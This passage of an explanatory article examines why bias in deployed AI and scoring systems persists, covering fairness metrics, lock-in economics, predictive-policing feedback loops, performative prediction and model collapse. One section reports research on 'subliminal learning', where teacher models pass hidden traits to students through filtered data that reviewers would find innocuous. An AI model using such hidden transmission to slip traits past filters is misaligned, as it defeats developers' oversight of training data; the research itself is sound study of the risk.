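# Path dependence in deployed AI systems: why biases are hard to audit and correct after adoption

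## What does path dependence mean for an AI system in use?

A process is path dependent when its present outcome depends on early events or choices. Economic historians developed the idea to explain why industries keep technical standards that few engineers would pick today. It matters for artificial intelligence because people act on an AI system's outputs, record what happens next, and adapt their procedures, contracts and habits to the system. The next version then learns from those records and has to fit those procedures. An error present at adoption can therefore remain after the staff who chose the system have left, and even after the software has been replaced.

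Predictive scoring systems, the older case, give each person a number, such as the chance of defaulting on a loan. Language models, which produce text, raise the same problems when an organisation uses them to rank job applicants or sort benefit claims. Both use machine learning, which means that software derives the rule from examples. Software that applies a rule an official wrote, such as refusing everyone below a certain income, is automated but does not derive its rule from examples, so it cannot pick up new errors from new data. An office may still find it just as hard to give up.

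### How a score becomes a decision

To make a loan-scoring system for a lender, the provider (the firm that builds or sells the system) gathers records of past loans. It chooses the inputs, such as income, existing debts and payment history, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. The lender cares whether people can carry the debt, but the label is something narrower that a database happens to hold, such as whether the borrower missed three payments in the first year. The model learns from the old records how the inputs relate to the label, then turns a new applicant's inputs into a score. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sets a threshold that turns the score into a decision, such as refusing anyone who scores 50% or more.

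Suppose the lender scores 100 applicants and, to find out how good the scores are, lends to all of them.

| Score (predicted chance of default) | Applicants | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Predicted and observed frequencies agree in every row, so the score is well calibrated. With the threshold at 50%, the lender would flag the 20 people who scored 65%. Thirteen of them defaulted, so the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who defaulted) is 65%. The other seven were among the 70 people who repaid, so the false positive rate is 10%. The lender would also miss 17 of the 30 defaulters, a false negative rate of 57%.

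If the lender lowers the threshold to 40%, it catches 25 of the 30 defaulters, but the false positive rate rises to 36% and the positive predictive value falls to 50%. The model is the same and only the deployer's choice of threshold has changed, which is one reason it makes little sense to ask about a model's error rates without asking who set the threshold.

AUC does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. Of the 2,100 such pairs in the table, the defaulter scores higher in 1,359 and ties in 532, so AUC is 0.77, where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect ranking. Halving every score would leave AUC at 0.77 but make the scores poorly calibrated, so a good AUC does not guarantee good calibration.

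### Three things people mean by bias

People use "bias" for at least three different findings about a system like this one.

A score has systematic error when it is consistently too high or too low. For example, the score is too high if only 25% of the people given a 40% chance of default actually default. The error may affect everyone or only one group, and it is harder to find when it is in the label. If branch staff record late payments more strictly for some customers than for others, the model can predict the recorded late payments perfectly and still be wrong about who pays late.

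Error rates are unequal when, among people who would have repaid, the lender refuses a larger share of one group than of another. Outcomes are unequal when the lender refuses a larger share of one group than of another, whether or not the applicants would have repaid.

A system can have one of these without the others, and sometimes it has to. The error measures obey an identity that follows from their definitions. Write *p* for the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, and abbreviate the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value as FPR, FNR and PPV:

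FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the 100 applicants, with a base rate of 30%, this gives the 10% false positive rate found above. A second group with a base rate of 50% and the same predictive value and false negative rate would have a false positive rate of 23%. No adjustment of the model removes this conflict unless the base rates match or the predictions are perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups, with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score calibrated by construction. At every common threshold, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates, but then two people with the same score can get different decisions. The same conflict underlay the public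 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants.

A measured gap between groups is not enough to show whether a system is unfair. A higher false positive rate in one group may mean that the decision-maker applies a harsher threshold to that group, but *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that it may also mean only that the group has a higher base rate.

The obvious alternatives also have problems. An investigator can compare decision rates after adjusting for credit score, income and savings, but *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that this assumes access to every relevant factor. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing success rates instead. If approved applicants from one group repay more often, the lender was probably holding that group to a higher standard. But repayment rates can also differ when the lender applies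 the same standard to everyone. Suppose a lender approves all applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If half the approved applicants in one group have an 85% chance and half have a 95% chance, while all those in the other group have an 85% chance, the groups' repayment rates will be 90% and 85%.

Statisticians call this infra-marginality, because the average over everyone above a threshold is a poor guide to where the threshold is. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) constructs a worse case, in which police search "red" and "blue" drivers. Officers search blue drivers when they think the chance of guilt is at least 25%, but search red drivers only at 30%, so they discriminate against the blue group. Yet search rates and hit rates both suggest discrimination against the red group. The rates mislead because innocent and guilty drivers are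 easier to tell apart in the blue group.

None of this shows that a system is fair, either. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) agrees that different base rates produce different error rates even when the computation is correct, but it also examines where the base rates come from. Arrest figures reflect redlining, stop-and-frisk and decisions about which streets to patrol. A model that predicts arrests accurately can still reproduce the effects of these practices. Judging a gap in error rates requires knowing how the labels were produced, what threshold each group faced, and how much a wrong decision harms the person it affects.

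### Keyboards, technologies and institutions

The standard illustration of path dependence is the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its typebars from jamming, and how the arms maker Remington took over the design in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs were appearing that did not jam and so did not need the layout. Instructors then began teaching touch typing for the Remington keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines adopted it too.

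David names three conditions that together produced this result. The parts of the system (keyboards and typists' memories) had to fit one another, the cost of using the layout fell as more people used it, and the investment in training was hard to reverse. He also notes that changing the machines was getting cheaper while changing the typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the people. Retraining an AI model may likewise cost less than retraining everyone who has learned to work with the old one.

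*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models path dependence mathematically. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable with every adoption, which economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, gives a numerical version in which an adopter's natural preference is worth 2 points and every ten earlier adoptions add 1 point. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everybody chooses A and its lead keeps growing. This is lock-in, in which people keep an option they would not choose afresh because switching would take too much money or effort. Which technology becomes locked in depends on which adopters happen to arrive early.

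With diminishing returns, adopters in the same model instead drift towards whichever technology is behind, the market settles near an even split, and early accidents stop affecting the outcome. It is therefore a factual question whether use reinforces a given AI system's starting point or wears it away. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises some forecasts of gradual AI catastrophe for including the feedback that makes things worse but leaving out the feedback that would counteract it.

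Political scientists have also applied path dependence to institutions. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that many writers mean little more by the term than "history matters". He reserves it for processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely because leaving becomes harder. He takes four sources of this effect from Arthur: large set-up costs, learning by use, gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the eventual winner. An office that relies on a score can have all four. It has already paid to connect the score to its records, its staff know the score's quirks, neighbouring agencies accept it, and its managers picked the vendor they expected to survive.

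Recent work on AI mostly refines these older ideas. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes organisations that fit their development processes, tests and staff skills to one company's models, so that they come to depend on the means of producing software as well as on the software. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's payoff to people who hand work to AI. The benefit to each user is *P*/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* the effort they take, *n* the number of users and *r* the gain from doing as others do. *P* falls as *n* rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them. An extra user still makes the option more attractive as long as *r* is larger than the resulting drop in *P* divided by *C*, so people can keep adopting a practice while its results get worse. The model shows only that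 this is possible and doesn't estimate how often it happens.

### Was the mistake avoidable?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of path dependence theory, argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that writers on the subject conflate three claims of very different strength.

First-degree path dependence means that an early choice persists but does no harm, as when one of two equally good video formats wins by luck. Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turned out badly, but no one could have known at the time. Third-degree path dependence means that people chose a worse option when a better one was available and somebody knew or could have found out that it was better. Liebowitz and Margolis say that only this third kind is a market failure, and they expect it to be rare.

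Their argument uses Arthur's own example of a bad outcome. Technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises slowly with each adoption. B's payoff starts at 4 but rises faster, overtaking A's after 30 adoptions. Each newcomer picks A based on current payoffs, so B is never adopted. If adopters know how the payoffs will develop and expect many others to adopt, they will pick B from the start. If nobody knows, the outcome is bad luck. It is an avoidable mistake only if someone knows that B is better and still fails to profit from it, even though B's owner could sell below cost at first and earn the money back later.

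The history of video recorders supports their argument fairly well. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with longer recording times and outsold it within months. Sony's early lead did not hold against a product that buyers preferred. The QWERTY example is also weaker than it once seemed. Puffert reports that the pair had already shown in 1990 that claims of the rival Dvorak keyboard's dramatic superiority rested on dubious experiments, and that ergonomic studies put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

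Defenders of path dependence reply that their argument doesn't require the mistakes to have been avoidable. Puffert observes that most of their cases involve poor foresight, so nobody could have fixed them at the time. Pierson adds that even unavoidable mistakes are worth studying to understand why a society ended up where it did. He also doubts that markets can fix institutions, because nobody can patent a better court system and recoup the investment, and politicians work to short horizons under rules that favour the status quo.

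The critics' three degrees are useful for biased AI systems because they separate a deployer who could not have known from one who never checked. The critics' optimism is less convincing here, because it relies on somebody being able to profit from the correction, and the people whom a score wrongly flags are usually not the ones who buy it. A benefit claimant, for example, cannot switch to another welfare office. Even when the buyer does care, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that switching costs weaken the pressure on the vendor, who has little reason to repair a fault that a customer finds through monitoring if that customer cannot afford to leave.

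### The Collingridge dilemma

Some mistakes may come from ignorance at the start, but waiting for better information can make them harder to correct. David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology around 1980, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been simple to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now everyone can see the pollution, but other technologies have developed around the car, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are cheap to undo.

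Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that scholars cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with it. Croy does engage with it, and he raises a good objection. Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and someone who cannot predict the harms cannot tell how much to spend. He answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Scoring systems are now easier to forecast too. An agency that buys one in 2026 cannot know exactly how it will go wrong, but it can know to ask about the label and the error rates for each group. The rising cost of change is therefore the harder half of the dilemma.

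### Two tests

Two tests distinguish path dependence from plain bias: whether a different start would have produced a different present, and whether the system becomes harder to change as it is used more. The first test needs some care, because any old mistake would be absent if nobody had made it. It is met only if two organisations with the same needs, population and options today would still differ because they began differently. On the critics' account, VHS fails this test because it started behind and still won.

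A hypothetical benefits office covers two districts, north and south, with 10,000 claimants each, and 5% of claimants in both districts cheat. Because the office is in the north, it carries out 800 inspections there in the first year and 200 in the south, and finds 40 cheats in the north and 10 in the south. The provider trains a fraud score on these confirmed cases and counts everyone who wasn't inspected as honest. Northern claimants now look four times as risky, inspectors follow the score, and the next year's records repeat the pattern. This systematic error subjects honest northerners to more inspections. If the office had been in the south, southerners would have looked riskier instead. The system also becomes harder to change. In the first year, a few hundred random inspections would have exposed the problem. Five years later, the experienced inspectors all work in the north, the appeals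 procedure cites the score, and the provider's contract is based on its use. The system passes both tests for path dependence, and the mistake is third-degree because a random check was feasible from the beginning.

A second imaginary example is a clinic that uses a score to decide which patients to call in for a check-up. Each January the provider rebuilds the model from scratch on a national survey. The survey misses much of the illness among rural people, who see doctors less often, so their scores are too low. This is also a systematic error, and it may well hurt more people than the fraud score does. But the new model doesn't depend on which model the clinic used before. Staff see only a list of names, which any other score could produce, so switching to a better survey is about as hard in the tenth year as in the first. The clinic's system is biased without being path dependent. Delay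 prolongs the harm to rural patients but doesn't make the error harder to correct, whereas at the benefits office every year of delay does.

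## How does a system's output shape the data it later learns from?

Inspectors at the imaginary benefits office find fraud only where they look, and they use the fraud score to decide where to look. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data that later train or test it. Researchers have studied such loops most closely in predictive policing, where software uses records of past crime to choose where officers patrol. Some loops make the effect of an early chance event permanent, some erase it, and some produce an error that was not there at the start. Working out which will happen takes a little mathematics.

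### Two areas and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a precinct with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn represents the software and holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The model is generous to the software because it assumes that the officer's chance of finding a crime in an area equals the true crime rate there, so prejudice plays no part.

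Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 300 red balls for A and 100 black balls for B because police used to patrol A more. The officer visits A three times as often as B and so finds three times as many crimes there. New balls are therefore added in the same three-to-one ratio, and the data never show that the areas have equal crime. If the officer chose where to go each morning by tossing a fair coin, the data would show about as much crime in A as in B.

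In this case the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from the distribution Beta(*m*, *n*), where *m* and *n* are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The crime rate does not affect this distribution, because more crime only fills the urn faster. If the urn starts with 300 red and 100 black balls, the mean is 75% and the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, so the old patrol pattern hardly changes. With 3 red and 1 black, the mean is still 75%, but the standard deviation is 19 points, because the first few finds can change the ratio substantially. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

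Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Starting from the same 300 and 100 balls, the officer spends about 750 of the first 1,000 days in A and the rest in B, finding 75 crimes in A and 27 or 28 in B. A's share of the new records is 73%, slightly below its 75% share of the old ones, so its share of patrols falls. This happens at every split, and in the long run all patrols go to B, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52%.

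Only the case with equal crime rates is path dependent, since different old records would have led to permanently different patrols. With rates of 10% and 11%, every starting point leads to the same result. In this runaway amplification, the loop magnifies a one-point difference until one area gets no patrols, and it would do so even in a city with no history of biased policing.

Reaching the long-run outcome can take a very long time, though. On average, B's records grow in proportion to the 1.1th power of A's, so B's 100 balls catch up with A's 300 only when each area has about 18 million crimes on record. The old records would determine most of the patrols for as long as any police department would use the software. Software that discards old records reaches its long-run outcome sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn in which each ball has a 1% chance of vanishing every round,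 using drug crime figures from two districts of Oakland, California. The busier district warranted 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

### What residents' reports change

Police also hear about crimes from residents, who can call whether or not an officer is nearby. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in the two areas, *w* the weight that the software gives to crimes officers discover, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to reports. The share of patrols in A, *x*, settles where it equals A's share of the new records:

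*x* = [*wax* + (1 − *w*)*a*] / [*wax* + *wb*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *w*)(*a* + *b*)]

Suppose areas A and B have crime rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and the software gives crimes discovered by patrols a weight of 0.9 and reported crimes a weight of 0.1. A has a quarter of the crime and starts with a quarter of the patrols. Each day, A adds an average of 0.0325 to the weighted records (0.0225 from patrols and 0.01 from reports), while B adds 0.2325. A therefore contributes only 12% of the new records, and its share of patrols starts to fall. It levels off at about 4.7%, less than a fifth of the 25% that A's crime warrants. If the software weighted reports and discoveries equally, A would end with about 18% of patrols, which is still too low.

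Reports remove the path dependence. When the crime rates are equal, the formula has only one solution, 50%, whatever the urn held at the start. Convergence to 50% is slow when reports have a small weight.

The feedback loop distorts the data because the number of crimes officers discover in an area depends on both how much crime there is and how often they go there. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a larger share of incidents from areas that officers visit more often. If the software sends officers to A on 90% of days and to B on the rest, the department discards 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If *x* is the share of days officers go to A, and *a* and *b* are the true crime rates, the expected additions to the data are *x* × *a* × (1 − *x*) for A and (1 − *x*) × *b* × *x* for B. Both contain *x* × (1 − *x*), so their ratio equals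 the ratio of the true crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same idea when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Residents' reports don't need this correction because they don't depend on patrols.

A police department can apply this correction to the data before the software receives them, so it doesn't need the vendor's code. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on the algorithm of PredPol, then a leading vendor, the predictions remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares. They acknowledge that the correction may fail unless officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go and residents report it at the true rate.

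### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) estimated where people in Oakland use illegal drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was roughly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

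Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. Like a forecast of earthquake aftershocks, the algorithm raises the predicted crime rate near each recorded crime for a while. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. This result does not require a feedback loop, because the algorithm is copying a pattern in the records. To look for a loop, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back in each day. Over the simulated year, the gap between the forecasts for targeted areas and the rest kept growing. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

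The study also did not use PredPol's actual predictions, as the news organisation The Markup (2021) pointed out. Other critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that drug crime was the only kind with an independent estimate. About 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which tends to happen indoors. Lum also argued that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong. This seems right, since the simulation adds crimes wherever the algorithm sends police.

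*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on a randomised trial with real officers, which the simulations lacked. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police gave officers a daily map marked with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm that Mohler had co-invented picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. Officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked the boxes.

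Across the divisions as a whole, the ethnic mix of people arrested hardly differed between analyst days and algorithm days. In Foothill, for example, police arrested 117 Black, 700 Latino and 199 white people on analyst days, and 118, 756 and 218 on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, arrests were much higher on algorithm days, but reported crime was also higher, because the algorithm had picked busier places.

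| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 (adjusted for fewer days) | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The trial by Brantingham and colleagues is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not quickly change who got arrested, but much weaker evidence against a feedback loop. The algorithm learned from burglaries and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves, and not from drug arrests. Analyst days and algorithm days also took place in the same divisions, so if patrols had slowly distorted the crime records, the distortion would have affected both methods and the comparison would have missed it. The samples inside the prediction boxes are also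 small. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the boxes on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days, a gap that could easily be chance but could also be real. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that there would be reason for pessimism if the software learned from arrests or discretionary crimes.

The comparison with human analysts matters because older methods can have the same fault. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps, which plot where recorded crime is densest. The study used Baltimore crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. Patrols clustered under both methods. PredPol was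 the most accurate in seven of the eight settings and on average divided patrols most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five, but its bias grew faster. In some settings, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods. A city that abandons machine learning for a simpler map therefore keeps the feedback loop, and the direction of the bias depends on the city's own records.

Relying on victims' reports can also bias predictions, because filtering patrol data can't restore crimes that nobody reported. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which the models learned only from crimes that victims reported. Districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

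### When a prediction changes what happens

Patrol software mostly changes which crimes police record, but a prediction can also change the event it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk, which makes the loan harder to repay and a default more likely. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a high predicted chance of death, who then dies as predicted. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a hospital expects a patient to return within weeks and arranges follow-up care that keeps the patient well. Prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts because people act on it is called performative prediction.

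Suppose that 10% of a lender's borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point to actual defaults. If the lender starts with a prediction of 60%, then 40% default. The retrained model predicts 40%, so 30% default, and later predictions fall through 30% and 25% towards 20%. If the lender started with a prediction of zero instead, later predictions would rise through 10% and 15% towards the same 20%. At 20%, the prediction matches the outcome and retraining returns the same model, which theorists call performatively stable. Every starting prediction leads to 20%, so this loop is not path dependent.

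A stable model can still do harm. These borrowers default twice as often as they would have without predictions, yet the lender sees a perfectly calibrated score. Suppose a second group would also default 10% of the time without predictions, but has less money to spare, so each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.8 points to its default rate. Its predictions settle at 50%. The two groups have the same underlying risk but end up with scores of 20% and 50%, even though the original data was unbiased.

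Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly people respond. The standard theorem, which dates from 2020 and which Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, restate, uses the quantity

ρ = *L*β/α

where *L* is how far the data shift when the model changes, β is how abruptly the slope of the training error can change, and α is how steeply the error curves upwards around its minimum. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any start. In the lending example with squared error, ρ is 0.5 for one group and 0.8 for the other. If each predicted point added 1.5 points, the predictions would go from zero to 10%, 25%, 47.5% and onwards until everybody defaulted.

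Retraining can also make a model alternate forever between opposite predictions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example that can be pictured as a school that helps only pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. Pupils who get help always graduate, and those who don't always fail. If the model predicts 0% for everyone, they all get help and graduate. The retrained model then predicts 100%, so the help stops and everyone fails, and the next model predicts 0% again. Real effects are less extreme, but Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin schools that use such a cutoff, where the chance of graduating jumps for pupils just below it.

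Three papers from 2026 address what can be done when the feedback is strong. Anagnostides and colleagues examined whether a better method could find a stable model where retraining fails. They found that in the worst case, once ρ exceeds 1 by even a small margin, the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly as the model changes. The result concerns the hardest cases, and it doesn't show that any particular credit score is one of them.

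Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by having the deployer keep a series of models and pick one at random for use, rather than rely on a single model. The series must come from a learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. However people respond, the mixture then becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have predicted the resulting data noticeably better. In the school example, the predictions of a model trained on all the records so far, rather than only the latest batch, stop swinging wildly and hover around 50%. The pupils still get help in only about half of the rounds, because stability concerns how well the predictions fit, not how well the pupils do.

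Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps ordinary retraining but adds a penalty that shrinks each new prediction towards zero. Write *s* for the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, *k* for the strength of the feedback and δ for the penalty. Then

next prediction = (*s* + *k* × current prediction)/(1 + δ)

This converges to *s*/(1 + δ − *k*) whenever *k* lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. For the lender whose predictions diverged, with *s* at 10% and *k* at 1.5, a penalty of 1 makes them settle at 20%. The penalty changes the exact level but preserves the ranking of cases. If clicks on a platform depend 90% on where an item appears and 10% on its quality, Hardt shows that suitably penalised retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

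This encouraging result explains why residents' reports helped in the urn model, since they too are a signal that does not depend on the patrols. But it has limits that matter for bias. The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if everyone responds equally strongly to predictions, and the two groups of borrowers did not. The independent signal can also carry an old error, such as a badly recorded label. Finally, the proof requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, but a lender that refuses a whole group never learns who in it would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

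The starting point of a feedback loop matters when the loop has more than one stable outcome. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies systems whose users stay if the predictions are accurate and leave if they are not. In a dictation app whose users have one of two accents, for example, the model fits whichever accent supplies more of the recordings. Those users stay and invite their friends, so the next model fits them even better. Either accent could take over, and which one does can depend on the initial mix. If the company never retrains the model, the group with the higher accuracy at launch takes over. Average accuracy then rises even though the model hasn't improved, because the people it served badly have left.

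Saig and Rosenfeld prove that with unlimited data and computing power, a mix of both groups is possible under retraining but unstable. Some ordinary imperfections, such as limited data and noisy labels, can make it stable. Their paper also raises the possibility that a system that has been running for years looks fair, with equal accuracy across its current users, only because the others have left.

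### Models that learn from other models

Some of the text that language models learn from now comes from other language models. Developers also deliberately train small models on the answers of larger ones, a practice called distillation. Each generation of models could exaggerate the biases of the one before.

Hardt's paper analyses an idealised case in which each new model reproduces its training data exactly. Suppose the first model makes nurses female in 90% of its stories, compared with 70% in fresh human text, a gap of 20 points. If each successor learns from 90% model-written and 10% fresh text, the gap shrinks by a tenth each generation, leaving about 7 points after ten generations and 2.4 after twenty. With no fresh text, the gap neither grows nor shrinks. This is a simple form of path dependence, in which every successor repeats what the first model did.

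Keeping old data slows the recovery. Suppose developers add each batch, again one-tenth fresh, to a pool that began at the size of one batch, and never delete anything. After 1,000 generations, about half of the original gap remains. The calculation also measures the gap against the fresh text, so if human writers make 90% of nurses female, or have picked up the habit from AI-written stories, nothing corrects the model.

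A bias can grow only if a model doesn't exactly copy the distribution it learns from, and a limited sample can cause this. If a dialect word makes up 1% of the relevant words in a model's output and the next model learns from only 100 of those words, there is a 37% chance that the dialect word never appears in the sample. Without fresh text, it can then never come back. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many rare expressions. Hardt cites several studies in which repeated training on generated text lost variety or otherwise degraded, and others in which real data kept the process stable. The theory can't predict how much this amplifies bias against particular groups in deployed models.

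### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A bias can still spread to models trained on generated text after a developer has filtered it out of that text. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a teacher model could pass a trait to a student model through data that seemed unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and separators, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of answers before training, and in as many as 50% after training on numbers from a teacher told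 that it loved wolves.

The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student that reached 50% had the same prompt in training and testing, and its figure dropped to 13% when the prompt was removed from the test. With a different prompt in both training and testing, one that told the student it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 98%. Dolphins never transferred, and nothing transferred to a student based on Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not cover those models.

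*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student models need not share initial weights, training text, size or architecture for traits to spread between them. Researchers first thought that the two had to share the same base model, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes the effect as most consistent when they do. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of transfer in models that process images, and it got stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

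Ordinary text can also transmit a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that preferred a particular animal to paraphrase text while keeping its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised student models' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. This result is more worrying than the one with numbers because developers do use models to rewrite training text, and a reviewer who checked the meaning of every sentence would find nothing wrong.

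According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer of a trait from teacher to student depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or digits, and hiding those positions from the student mostly prevents it. Finding them requires comparing teachers that differ in the trait, so the developer needs some idea of what to look for. Testing the student only for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough. In tests with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour also made the student favour similar colours more.

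A preference for an animal is very different from bias in a hiring tool. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also notes that an experiment with a teacher model that likes owls cannot distinguish a student that has learned to like owls from one that merely mentions them more often. The distinction hardly matters for animals, but it matters in hiring, where a model that mentions an ethnic group more often poses a different problem from one that ranks its members lower. These experiments do not show which of the two a student would learn.

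## How do the people who use a system take on its errors?

People can pick up traits from a model's output too. Suppose the fraud score at the imaginary benefits office is too high for lodgers, meaning claimants who rent a room in someone else's home. An inspector may trust the score over the evidence in the file, which psychologists call automation bias. After some months, the inspector may come to believe that lodgers cheat, and this inherited bias may continue when the score is unavailable. The inspector may also get worse at judging files of any kind from relying on the score, an effect researchers call deskilling. Switching off the score ends automation bias at once, but inherited bias and deskilling could persist.

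### Following biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés with advice from simulated AI systems, some of them racially biased. The trade magazine HRD summarises the results in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When the advice moderately favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, whichever it was, so their own prejudices can't explain the preference. When the bias was severe, they picked the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

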